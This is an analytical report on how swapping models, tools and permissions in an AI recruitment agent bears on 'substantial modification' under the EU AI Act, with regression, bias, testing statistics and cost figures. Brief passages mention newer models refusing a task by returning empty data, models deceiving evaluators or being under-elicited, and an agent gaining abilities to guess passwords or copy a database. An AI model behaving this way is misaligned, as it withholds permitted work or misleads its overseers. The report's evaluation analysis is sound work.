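Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab also looked for the causes in the Gemini Flash models. They used Gemini 3.8 Flash to classify the errors and checked a sample of 50 by hand. With the simpler instructions, the newer model focused too heavily on one detail in 31.3% of the cases that got worse. With the list of questions, the final grade contradicted the model's sound reasoning in 18.3%. A recruiter could miss the second kind of error because the written reason next to an applicant's name would look fine.

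Predicting which cases a new model will handle worse would help a provider. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to do this with small open models released between 2023 and 2025. They tested signals such as the new model's confidence and how far its answer probabilities had moved from the old model's. None worked best across all tasks and updates. Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model gave a clear net gain in only one of the three cases they highlight, and a provider can't do this after the old model's forced retirement.

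### Bias, refusals and rule-following

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models as recruiters. It used pairs of applications for real US entry-level jobs that were identical except for the name, with one name typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, answering yes or no to whether each applicant should get a telephone interview. The table gives the difference between the two groups' rates of yes answers for two model families.

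| Model | Released | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points in favour of white names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points in favour of Black names |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | None detected |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | None detected |

Differences by sex changed direction too. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80. Some of these models differ in size as well as age, and one-word answers are simpler than a ranking, so the figures don't predict what a particular upgrade will do. They do show that a provider can't test only for the bias its old model had, because a correction for a preference for men might add to a preference for women after a swap.

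Replacing the model can also change which tasks the agent refuses. In the *Test Before You Deploy* trial, Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty data for security reasons in a task that the older Haiku 3.5 completed. If a recruitment agent's new model did this with a CV, the software might treat the applicant as having no qualifications. The provider should count empty results separately from low rankings.

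Written rules may not have the same effect on a new model. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three open models the same role description, memories and rules, and ran 5,760 tests in 12 regulated fields. They first asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then gave it a case and challenged its decision, sometimes citing an urgent deadline or pressure from a manager. The initial answers all committed to full compliance, but the decisions differed between models. Only some swaps between models changed the agent's behaviour significantly. The role description and memories greatly improved compliance in one model and made almost no difference in the other two.

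These models came from different developers, so they may differ more than two versions of one model would. But asking a new model whether it will follow the rules clearly does not establish that it will.

The new model may also pick up habits from the old one. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) describes agents that keep their history when they switch models between sessions. When a larger Qwen model inherited a smaller one's history, signs that it was verifying its work fell nearly to the smaller model's level. A provider should therefore test a new model with the history it will inherit. The recruitment agent keeps nothing after a vacancy closes, so its provider can avoid the problem by switching models between vacancies.

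### The compute test for modified models

The AI Act has separate obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models, and a company that modifies such a model can become its provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when this happens. The main question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. As an indication, the Commission uses the amount of computation. The company becomes the provider if

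modification compute > ⅓ × original training compute

Developers measure training compute in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. If a supplier used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model, a company that fine-tunes it becomes a model provider when the fine-tuning uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the original amount. If the company doesn't know the original amount and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

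The European Commission repeats the one-third figure in its *General FAQ* and expects most fine-tuning to fall below it. A company whose modification exceeds the threshold has to document only that modification and the new training data, unless the model has systemic risk, which brings further duties. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission (2025) says its approach may change as technology and the market develop.

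This test determines who has obligations for the model. It does not determine whether the agent built on that model has been substantially modified:

| Change | Result of the compute test | Effect on the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Brief fine-tuning on recruiters' past decisions | Far below the threshold | May be substantial, because the agent could learn the recruiters' biases |
| Huge amount of extra training in a language the agent never uses | Above the threshold | May not be substantial, if tests find no effect on rankings |
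| Swap to another company's model | Does not apply, because the agent's provider has not modified a model | Depends on the new model's behaviour |
| Silent update by the original supplier | Does not apply to the original supplier | Depends on the updated model's behaviour |

The last row shows most clearly why the two questions are separate. The Commission treats everything a supplier does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. An updated model can therefore legally be the same model even when the update changes how the agent using it ranks applicants.

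When a customer fine-tunes a model through a supplier's online service, the customer provides the examples but the supplier's computers do the training, which raises the question of who modified the model. The Commission says that control over the model's parameters may be an important factor in deciding this. Either way, the agent's behaviour may have changed.

### A better risk score and two untouched systems

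CERRE's hospital example, mentioned earlier, has four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk of death or serious complications before surgery. System B suggests anaesthetic doses and is more cautious with high-risk patients. System C monitors patients on the ward and uses A's score to set its alarms. System D helps allocate beds and plan discharges, partly based on C's estimate of how likely a patient is to deteriorate.

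A's planned recalibration improves the score for elderly patients. Suppose it lowers an 80-year-old's estimated risk from 12% to 8%, below the 10% cutoff for the high-risk class. The patient is now classed as low-risk, so B suggests a less cautious dose and C waits longer before sounding an alarm.

The patient may be less safe even if the new estimate is right. The old score put most elderly patients in the high-risk class, so the vendors of B and C may have barely tested their low-risk settings on 80-year-olds. If C reacts too late, D may also receive an estimate that is too low and suggest sending the patient home early.

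None of the four systems has clearly undergone a substantial modification. A's update was planned and assessed, and nobody changed the other three. CERRE leaves it to future guidance to settle where the modification is in such a case and who is responsible. It points to the rules on supplier agreements in Article 25(4) and on monitoring after sale in Article 72. Article 72 requires providers to monitor interactions with other AI systems where relevant, so A's provider can't look only at its own accuracy figures.

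The hospital is probably the only party that knows about all the connections. Until the vendors of B and C have tested the new score, it could show that score only to doctors and keep sending the old one to B and C. That would take some effort, but it would deal with the danger without a new assessment of four systems.

Replacing an agent's model can affect other programs that use its output. Suppose the recruitment agent gives each applicant a score, and a separate program invites everyone above 70. A new model scores everyone five points higher. The ranking is identical, so the agent passes its own tests, but more people get invitations. The provider should test the scale of the scores as well as their order.

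### Change 7: the same results, or better for most

As with the other six changes, the provider did not declare the swap at the initial assessment, and the answers follow CERRE's reading.

In the first version, the new model matches the old one on every measure in the provider's record. The replacement is probably not a substantial modification, because the purpose is the same and the evidence shows no effect on compliance. The provider would update the technical documentation, record its reasons and tell recruiters about the new model.

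Comparing a new model with the old model's baseline can only reveal changes in what the baseline measured. The recruitment agent's baseline has no tests with hidden instructions and no figures on refusals, so matching results would be little evidence of security or robustness. The provider should add those tests and run them on both models before the old one is retired, because nobody can run new tests on it afterward.

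The old and new models can also shortlist the same number of applicants but choose different people. If each shortlists 100 applicants from the test set but 25 of the names differ, the provider should check how much the old model's shortlists varied from run to run. If they varied by about 25 names, the difference means little. If the old model picked nearly the same 100 people every time, the new one is applying different criteria, and the provider has to find out what they are before it can say that compliance is unaffected.

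One could reasonably argue that replacing the model is a substantial modification, because Recital 128 gives a new operating system as an example, and a new model can alter an agent's behaviour far more. But the article takes precedence over the recital, and good test results are evidence that compliance is unaffected.

In the second version, the new model is more accurate overall but worse for applicants returning to work after a long break. The numbers here are invented, and "correct" means that the agent agreed with a panel of experienced recruiters about whether an applicant was suitable:

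| Applicants | Correct with the old model | Correct with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Returning after a long break (40) | 32 (80%) | 26 (65%) |
| All others (360) | 288 (80%) | 314 (87%) |
| Total (400) | 320 (80%) | 340 (85%) |

If repeated tests confirm the difference, this counts as a substantial modification under CERRE's reading, because accuracy has changed for a particular group. There is also a new risk of discrimination, since people returning after a long break are often women who have cared for children.

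The new model harms different people, even though it makes 60 mistakes instead of 80. The provider could object that the total risk has fallen, and that is a good reason to want the new model. But an applicant whom the agent now wrongly ranks low doesn't benefit from its more accurate rankings of others, and the old assessment contains no evidence that the new difference is acceptable.

A new assessment would not by itself make the agent lawful. The provider might find that the gap is too large to supply the agent with this model. It could then change the instructions, for example by telling the model not to count career breaks against applicants, and test again. If the results for every group returned to at least the old level and nothing else got worse, the combined change would be back in the first version. If the provider can't close the gap and the supplier is about to retire the old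 model, the provider has to find a third model or withdraw the agent.

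## Proposed thresholds and what each would catch

For most of the seven changes, the answer depends on whether compliance "is affected", and two careful providers could judge that differently. A sharper threshold would make the outcome easier to predict. Hardly anyone has published one for agents, so several of the rules in this table are adapted from related laws, and nobody has yet proposed them in this form.

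| Rule | A new assessment is due when | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The agent's use goes beyond the purpose that the provider assessed | Construction from one half of Article 3(23) |
| Risk | A change creates any hazard the provider had not assessed, or makes a known harm more likely or more severe | Construction from the Blue Guide and the cybersecurity guidance; CERRE proposes a milder version |
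| Action list | The agent can newly do something on a fixed list without a person's approval: pay, message outsiders, run code or write something that nobody can undo | Construction |
| Measurement | Tests show that the agent's abilities or failure rate differ from the baseline by more than a set margin | Published in part, for models and for drift in agents |
| Frontier-model rules | A developer significantly updates one of the most capable models | In force for models; extending them to agents is a construction |
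| Periodic review | A fixed date arrives, and the changes since the baseline together amount to a substantial modification | Published suggestion by CERRE |

### What CERRE recommends

CERRE's June 2026 paper comes closest to a complete proposal. CERRE recommends that the Commission's AI Office publish guidance with criteria, a typology of changes and lists of examples, rather than a single trigger.

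The criteria already described are new or heightened risks and significant effects on performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. CERRE would add numerical thresholds where feasible, as long as they do not favour one technology over another.

The typology sorts changes into four layers. The last column applies them to the recruitment agent.

| Layer | CERRE's examples | Recruitment agent |
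|---|---|---|
| Model | Fine-tuning, unlearning, new types of data | A newer model (change 7) |
| System | External tools, data sources, revised instructions | Web search (change 3) |
| Safeguards | Reconfigured filters, different safety thresholds | Someone switches off a filter that hides applicants' ages |
| Organisation | Human oversight, responsibility for monitoring, transfer of control | Rejections without approval (change 5) |

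The layers give no minimum size, so a provider still has to decide whether a change in any of them is big enough.

The lists would give examples of changes that do and do not qualify as substantial modifications, as the medical device guidance does. CERRE doesn't draft the entries. Entries for agents would need conditions, because "adding a calendar" could go on either list. An entry with a condition, such as "adding free and busy times that the software withholds until the ranking is final", could go on the list of minor changes.

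CERRE wants the guidance to be as usable for engineering and product teams as for lawyers. This approach suits AI agents because the person who widens an agent's permissions is often an administrator who has never read Article 3(23).

CERRE also warns against interpreting "substantial modification" so broadly that providers stop improving their systems for fear of new obligations. It says routine changes should generally not count. Because many small updates can add up to a large one, the AI Office could consider periodically reassessing them together, though CERRE would weigh this against the extra burden.

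The series had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. CERRE also discussed the drafts with regulators, EU institutions and civil society groups, and it states that the companies bear no responsibility for the contents. The warning has merit regardless of who supported the series, because a provider that postpones correcting biased rankings to avoid paperwork harms applicants. But the word "routine" alone cannot distinguish adding a calendar from adding a payment service, since connecting tools is routine for anyone who runs an agent.

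### A change of purpose, or any added risk

A rule based only on purpose would be the easiest for providers to follow. The provider would compare the agent's use with its instructions and sales material, run no tests, and could update everything else freely. Lawmakers already use this approach in Article 25(1)(c) for systems outside the high-risk class. The rule can also handle some of the complexity of agents, because the Commission, in its draft guidelines, judges linked components by the purpose they serve together.

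CERRE points out that the Act's definition is neutral, so a substantial modification could also change a system's purpose in a way that takes it out of the high-risk class. This might happen if the software company removed the agent's ranking function and left only interview scheduling.

None of these sources recommends purpose as the sole test. An agent that ranks applicants for shop jobs keeps the same purpose if it starts reading their social media accounts or if a model swap doubles its mistakes, so a test based only on purpose would count neither change as substantial.

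The risk rule covers any kind of change, including changes to human oversight. Its nearest precedents are the Blue Guide and the Commission's cybersecurity guidance, but neither requires a new assessment for every added risk. Under CERRE's rule of thumb for the Blue Guide, for example, the change must also make new protective measures necessary. The strict version in the table omits this condition.

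Without a minimum effect size, the rule would apply to tiny changes. If calendar access raised the share of wrongly ranked applicants from 2.00% to 2.01%, which is one more person in 10,000, the provider would have to do a new assessment. CERRE's warning against an expansive reading applies directly to this version of the rule.

A risk rule also has to specify whether improvements can offset new harm. The newer model, for example, made fewer mistakes overall but more about people returning from a long break. Counting each group separately is fairer to the people affected, but the more groups and harms a provider counts, the more likely it is that something got slightly worse. This makes it even more important to set a minimum size for the increases in harm that count.

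This precedent may change. CERRE reported in June that the framework behind the Blue Guide was under review for a planned European Product Act.

### A fixed list of actions

An administrator can apply an action list without knowing statistics or law, because the configuration shows whether the agent can now take a listed action, such as sending money without approval. The administrator can check this before the tool goes live, while a risk assessment may take weeks and measuring a failure rate requires test runs.

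The nearest published work is by Nannini and colleagues, though they do not propose such a list as the threshold for a substantial modification. They argue that a provider's basic task is to list the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. They also match nine kinds of agent to the laws that their actions can trigger. They hold that an agent's legal position depends on its field of use, what it does and whose rights it affects, but an action list covers only what it does.

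A threshold based on a list of actions is both too broad and too narrow. It would cover an agent that texts customers "your parcel has arrived" as well as one that rejects job applicants, because both send messages to outsiders without approval. But it would miss tools that only read, which can change a decision completely. If a recruitment agent gets access to applicants' medical histories, the list would not apply, because the agent performs no new action.

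The wording of each entry also affects what it catches. "Payments" would catch a purchase of office paper for €5, while "payments over €1,000" would allow 50 payments of €900, or €45,000 in total. A limit on the daily total would close that gap. An entry for code execution would need to specify what the code can reach, as the baseline record does.

The version of the list in the table counts only actions that the agent can newly take without approval. If it counted every new type of action, giving the recruitment agent an email tool would trigger a new assessment even if recruiters still checked each message. Removing that check later would be more dangerous, but it would not trigger an assessment because email would no longer be new.

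### Measuring abilities

Under a measurement rule, the provider would compare results instead of judging the change itself. It would keep the baseline version, give it and the modified version the same tasks, and score both the same way.

For models, there is a detailed proposal on the measure, though not on the threshold. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, propose scoring a model in four broad areas of ability and adding up the differences between the old and new versions:

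d = |new₁ − old₁| + |new₂ − old₂| + |new₃ − old₃| + |new₄ − old₄|

Suppose a model starts with 60 points in every area. One update raises the first score to 64, and another raises the second to 65. The updates have distances of 4 and 5, and the final model is 9 points from the original. Under a hypothetical limit of 6, each update would pass by itself, but the pair would not. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer adding the differences across areas to taking the largest one, which would be only 5 here. The distances of successive updates add up exactly only if no score reverses direction. If the second update returned the first score to 60, the final model's distance from the original would be less than the sum of the two updates' distances.

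They set no limit and call the choice a matter of policy. They also leave out tools. In their framework, tool use and the software around a model may improve its performance and change what it can do, but the model itself stays the same. So if the recruitment agent gets an email tool, its model's distance is zero. To use the method for agents, a provider would have to test the whole agent with its tools connected, which goes beyond their proposal. They note that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risks, may change while its abilities stay the same, but leave that for future work.

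An ability score can hide different decisions about individuals. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a second measure that compares answers one by one and corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two versions of the agent each judge 80% of applicants correctly as suitable or unsuitable. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of applicants. If they instead agree on 90%, they still disagree on 10% of applicants despite being equally accurate, and κ is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69, where 1 means complete agreement.

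Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the broad scores better suited to general-purpose models, partly because the second measure depends heavily on the chosen test questions. The second measure is more useful for a recruitment agent because the provider has one task to test and the applicants care about their own results.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Failure rates are simpler to explain than ability scores, but a provider needs many runs to compare them. Suppose that the baseline agent fails in 2% of runs, with "failure" defined in advance, and the provider wants to detect a rise to 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The approximate number of runs for each version is

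n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the old failure rate and p₂ the new one. The value 1.96 corresponds to the two-sided 5% level and 0.842 to 80% power, the chance of detection. With 2% and 4%, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

The provider therefore needs about 2,280 independent runs in total. Smaller differences and rarer failures need many more:

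| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Runs of each version (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 135 |
| 2% | 5% | 590 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,820 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

The last row is a problem for agents with powerful permissions, because their worst failures should be rare. A provider will struggle to show by testing alone that an agent still leaks its database only once in 1,000 tasks.

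Independence is hard to achieve. The recruitment agent's provider can run each of its 400 test applications 20 times, but those 8,000 runs provide less information than 8,000 separate applications would, because an agent that misjudges a CV once will probably misjudge it again. If the correlation between repeated runs on the same CV is 0.5, the 8,000 runs provide about as much information as 8,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or roughly 760, independent ones. Testing both versions of the agent on the same CVs can recover some of the loss, because the comparison then depends only on the cases in which their results differ.

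Tests can also miss a drop in accuracy within a small group. In the earlier example, the share of correct results for 40 test applicants returning from a long break fell from 80% to 65%. With one run per applicant and a separate sample for each version, a test would detect a drop of that size only about a third of the time. The provider would need about 135 such applicants per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

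How the rule treats uncertainty may matter more than the margin. If the rule requires a new assessment only after a statistically significant rise in the failure rate, a provider that runs each version 400 times will miss a doubling from 2% to 4% about 62% of the time. Fewer runs make a miss more likely, so the provider benefits from testing less. The rule could instead require a new assessment unless the provider shows, with a 95% confidence interval, that any rise is below two percentage points. A provider that tests too little would then have to reassess. If both versions really fail 2% of the time, the provider needs about 770 runs of each for an 80% chance of showing that any rise is below that margin.

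The second design is better for high-risk agents, but it would send some harmless updates to a new assessment. Testing many measures at once increases that number. With 20 independent measures, each with a 5% false alarm rate, an unchanged agent has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The provider should choose a few main measures in advance or use a stricter limit for each.

### Stable failures, new abilities

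An agent can become more capable without failing its tests more often. Suppose the recruitment agent's new model misranks 2% of applicants, as the old one did. Unlike the old one, it may be able to guess a colleague's password or write a program that copies the whole applicant database. The ranking tests don't cover these abilities, so the failure rate stays at 2% even though an attacker who took over the agent could do far more damage than before.

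Easy tests also hide progress. If both versions solve every case, the provider can't tell whether the new one could solve cases ten times as hard. If users notice an agent has improved, they may give it harder work, where a 2% failure rate does more harm.

A provider's tests may also fail to bring out abilities that the model already has, a problem called under-elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice for the most capable models requires developers to use methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during the test. The tests must match how people are expected to use the model and what potential misusers could do. Suitable measures include giving the model tools, better instructions or more computation. An agent's provider should do the same, because testing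 a model without its email tool doesn't show what it would do with that tool.

The result of a test can depend on where the provider runs it. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine business in its offices, and Claude lost money. Months later, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the system did much better there. But at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. A comparison based only on Anthropic's offices would have shown a clear improvement.

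A provider could avoid a new assessment without falsifying any results. It could choose easy cases, leave out small groups, switch off the tools during the test, or define failure so narrowly that most mistakes don't count. It could also repeat the test and report only a result that shows no significant rise in the failure rate. If the rate has doubled and each test has an 80% chance of detecting the rise, there is a 49% chance that at least one of three tests will miss it.

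Setting the test cases, measures and number of runs before seeing the new version would prevent most of this. An authority could also keep some cases secret. Nannini and colleagues support automatic detection of drift beyond set limits, followed by reassessment, but acknowledge that hardly any validated methods exist for evaluating agents. It would therefore be premature for a law to require one particular test.

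### Triggers for frontier models

Developers of the most capable models already have duties to reassess them, mainly for severe or catastrophic harm. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which developers sign voluntarily, sets out the EU's version for models with systemic risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must complete a comprehensive risk process before major deployment decisions, such as releasing a new model or significantly updating an existing one. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, says they must also run lighter evaluations at suitable points throughout a model's life.

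The developer records the results in a Model Report for the AI Office. Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. One of the Code's examples is a material change in what the model can do, including through access to additional tools. A new tool can therefore trigger a reassessment of these models even without retraining.

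The European Commission explains that a model's autonomy and tool use can also determine whether it is designated as having systemic risk under the Act. The compute test for modified models is far less useful for judging new tools, because connecting a tool uses no training compute.

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A developer can still choose criteria that suit it, but outsiders can read them and compare them with what the developer does. The provider of a recruitment agent in the EU has no duty to publish its criteria for a substantial modification.

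Company frameworks usually base their thresholds on a model's dangerous abilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes thresholds for helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, replicating autonomously and automating AI research. Developers commit to testing whether a model is approaching these thresholds, and to strengthening security and safeguards if it is. Some frameworks have also used the amount of change to trigger an assessment. Anthropic's October 2024 framework required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that includes better training methods, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

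These rules are a poor fit for a recruitment agent. They apply to the model's developer, and an agent could unfairly reject thousands of applicants without approaching a threshold for biological weapons. If these rules were the only test for agents, the software company could make all seven changes without a new assessment.

The idea behind Measure 7.6 would carry over to ordinary high-risk agents better than its scope would. The provider would write down why it considered the agent's risks acceptable, and reassess them whenever a change materially undermined one of those reasons. For the recruitment agent, one reason might be "the agent cannot contact anyone". An email tool would plainly undermine that reason, but access to opening hours would not. None of these sources proposes this approach for ordinary high-risk agents. The approach's weakness is that the provider both writes the reasons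 and judges what "materially" means.

The Code also gives developers a reason to show that a change is harmless. Their publication duties are lighter for models that meet specific criteria as "similarly safe or safer", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, combines the Code with SB 53 and includes a section on updating model reports. An agent's provider could use the same structure, but would have to replace its catastrophic risks with harms such as discrimination.

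### Reviewing small changes together

A periodic review would help catch a series of small increases in failure rate that any test of individual changes could miss. Suppose an agent's failure rate rises by 0.3 percentage points with each of ten updates, from 2% to 5%. The provider would need about 36,700 runs of each version to detect the first increase, from 2.0% to 2.3%, but only about 590 runs of each to detect the whole rise by comparing the agent after the tenth update with the baseline.

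Article 3(23) already makes the initial assessment the baseline for judging changes. CERRE's backstop would add a point at which someone has to make that comparison. The rules for frontier models offer a precedent, since under the Code, signatories generally update the Model Reports of their most capable models at least every six months. Nannini and colleagues recommend regular snapshots, which would provide the versions to compare.

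The main drawback is delay. In the earlier example, removing approval raised the number of wrong rejections from six to 30 in every 1,000. With 1,000 rejections a month, an additional 144 people would be wrongly rejected before a review at six months. An agent's behaviour may also drift between scheduled reviews. Nannini and colleagues cite research in which the behaviour of systems with several agents deteriorated at an uneven pace that current monitoring is not designed to detect. Gardhouse and colleagues are sceptical of intermittent oversight more generally, because it does not give regulators suitable tools for supervising agents and intervening in their actions.

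The interval between reviews could depend on the number of changes as well as on time. An agent that gets one update a week will have had 26 by a six-monthly review, while another may have had none. A rule such as "every six months or after ten changes to tools, permissions or models, whichever comes first" would trigger a review of the first agent sooner. The provider would have to count each change separately, because combining ten new tools into one release would otherwise postpone the review.

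### The seven changes under all six rules

The table applies each rule on its own and assumes the provider had not declared the changes in advance. "Late" means a periodic review would find the change only after it had been in use. "With others" means the change would matter at the review only as part of a series.

| Change | Purpose | Risk | Action list | Measurement | Frontier-model rules | Periodic review |
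|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads calendars | No | Yes, if entries reach the model | No | No, if rankings match | No | With others |
| 2. Books and cancels interviews | If it chooses whom to invite | Yes | If invitations reach applicants | If tests include bookings | No | Late |
| 3. Searches the web | No | Yes | No | If tests include realistic search results | No | Late |
| 4. Emails after approval | No | Yes | No | If tests include emails | No | With others |
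| 5. Rejects without approval | If it makes the decision | Yes | Yes | If tests count sent emails | No | Late |
| 6. Ranks staff for promotion | Yes | Yes | No | No suitable baseline | No | Late |
| 7. New model, same results | No | No | No | No | Only for the model's supplier | With others |
| 7. New model, worse for one group | No | Yes | No | If tests separate the groups | Only for the model's supplier | Late |

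The risk rule catches the most, but it also includes calendar access and approved emails, which probably need no new assessment under the AI Act. A minimum size would exclude them if the software keeps calendar entries out of the ranking and recruiters reliably stop faulty emails. The provider would have to confirm both first, so the rule is slower to apply than the table suggests.

The rules disagree most about web search. The agent's purpose stays the same and it takes no listed action, but it now judges people on information they never submitted. A measurement rule should detect this, but the 400 test applicants are invented and have no web history, so searches would return little about them. The rankings would barely move, and the provider could conclude that nothing had changed. For a valid test, the provider would need volunteers with a real web presence, or a set of invented pages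 that includes false information and pages about other people with the same names.

When the agent can send rejections without approval, its measured failure rate depends on whether the provider counts the rejections it drafts or the ones applicants receive. The agent drafts 30 wrong rejections per 1,000 both before and after the change, so the rate for drafts stays at 3%. The rate for rejections received rises from 0.6% to 3%. The provider's measure should be the rate for rejections received, because the system it assessed included the recruiters' check.

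The promotion case shows why measuring performance cannot replace asking whether the agent's purpose has changed. The provider could measure how well the agent ranks current employees, but it has no earlier result for that task to compare against. Good scores on entry-level applicants would not be relevant. The purpose rule settles the case quickly if the original purpose was narrow.

By contrast, the two versions of the model swap look identical in the configuration and have the same purpose and actions. Only test results broken down by group distinguish them.

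The order of changes can alter the outcome too. Suppose the provider assessed an agent that reads private records and sends emails without approval, but reads nothing written by outsiders. Adding web search would not trigger the action list, because search is not a listed action, even though the agent would then have all the capabilities needed for the data theft described earlier. If the provider had instead assessed the agent with web search and later added the ability to send emails without approval, the list would have required a new assessment, even though the finished agent is the same. To treat both cases alike, the list would need an entry for the combination of private data, untrusted text and outgoing messages, whichever was added last.

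## What each threshold would cost

A rule that covers more changes makes providers do more work. They have to check every change, test some of them, update the documents and sometimes repeat the whole assessment. Some must also pay a notified body and wait for its decision. Nobody has published a cost estimate for any of the six rules, but official and industry figures exist for most of these steps.

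### What an assessment costs

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) puts the cost of compliance at €23,850 to €40,400 per high-risk system. It attributes this estimate to the European Commission but names no document, so readers can't check when or how the Commission made it. According to Mills, the estimate covers only systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules, and other systems cost more. The recruitment agent is one of those other systems. The estimate is also for initial compliance, which costs more than repeating part of the work after a change.

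The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) uses a figure of about €8,000 per system from the AI Act's original impact assessment. This covers only the cost of documentation and traceability and of providing information to users. The impact assessment put total compliance costs for providers of high-risk systems at a maximum of €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification.

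Those totals assume that standards are available. Without them, the European Commission expects costs to be 34% higher, based on a survey of companies. That estimate is probably too low, because it matches the survey answers only if the 40% of companies that gave no figure expected no increase. Among the companies that gave one, the average expected increase is about 57%.

Other estimates are far higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites costs of up to €400,000 for some systems and up to 17% on top of development costs. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, put the quality management system alone at €400,000 or more. Whether to count that system was already disputed while lawmakers were debating the Act. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), an analyst defends including it, while Commission staff call this misleading because most companies that make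 AI already have one. The dispute matters less for choosing a threshold, because a provider doesn't rebuild its quality system after each change.

Hourly rates explain some of the remaining gap. Voss criticised the impact assessment for using €32 an hour, and the Commission now uses about €40. *Effort Assessment & Go/No-Go*, a draft estimate by the industrial company Bauer Group, implies about €120. The company expects a first self-assessed system to take 268 to 536 hours and cost €32,000 to €64,000, then €12,000 to €25,000 a year.

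A repeated self-assessment should cost less than that, because the provider can reuse whatever the change did not affect. It should cost more than routine paperwork, which Jori, on a software vendor's blog, puts at 4 to 8 hours per release. There is no published figure for a repeat between these two.

Screening has no cost estimate of its own either. The closest is the Commission's estimate of 2.5 hours, or €100, for registering a system in the EU database. For testing, the earlier example needed about 2,280 runs to detect a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4%. If each run cost €0.20, the runs would cost €456, plus staff time to prepare them and check the results.

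### Fees and waiting times at notified bodies

The closest record of what outside review costs comes from medical devices. The European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025), a working document on device law, puts the average fee at about €17,500 for a change to a manufacturer's quality system and €52,500 for a change to a device's technical documentation. These fees don't include the manufacturer's own staff costs.

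The wait for a certificate can exceed a year. The Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) surveyed the 52 notified bodies for medical devices. In 65% of cases, they signed a contract within two months of the application. Of the bodies that had issued certificates, 62% then took 13 to 18 months to issue a new quality-system certificate. When the manufacturer also needed a product certificate, 51% took 13 to 18 months and 31% took 19 to 24. Approving a change should be quicker, but the survey has no separate times for changes.

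Medical device manufacturers account for 58% of the time certification takes and notified bodies for 42%, according to *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*. Only 14 of the 52 notified bodies told the Austrian National Public Health Institute that most of the submissions they receive are complete. In another round of the survey, reported in the institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), 48 of the 52 said that manufacturers ask to submit their technical documentation late. An AI provider with a good baseline record could avoid some of this delay.

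For AI systems, the only evidence of cost is a price list. BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) charges for at least three days of technical documentation review at €4,356 a day, plus €1,088 to reissue a certificate. The total is at least €14,156, or about €12,000 after the discount for small firms. BSI was still waiting to become a notified body under the AI Act when it published these prices. Nannini and colleagues found that no organisation had become one by early 2026, so waiting times are unknown.

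Most providers of Annex III systems will face neither the fees nor the queue, because they assess themselves. The recruitment agent's provider can begin a new assessment on the day it decides to make a change, and might finish in weeks. Its main cost is staff time. Medical device figures would greatly overstate its costs, but device manufacturers also get an independent check, which the recruitment provider doesn't.

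### How often agents change

No one appears to have published counts of how often companies give their agents new tools, permissions or models. CERRE notes that short update cycles are common in the AI industry but gives no number. Model releases give a partial indication. The small version of GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, and Xu and Wu compared GPT-5.4 with two successors in a paper from the same year. A provider that followed every release would have replaced its model at least twice.

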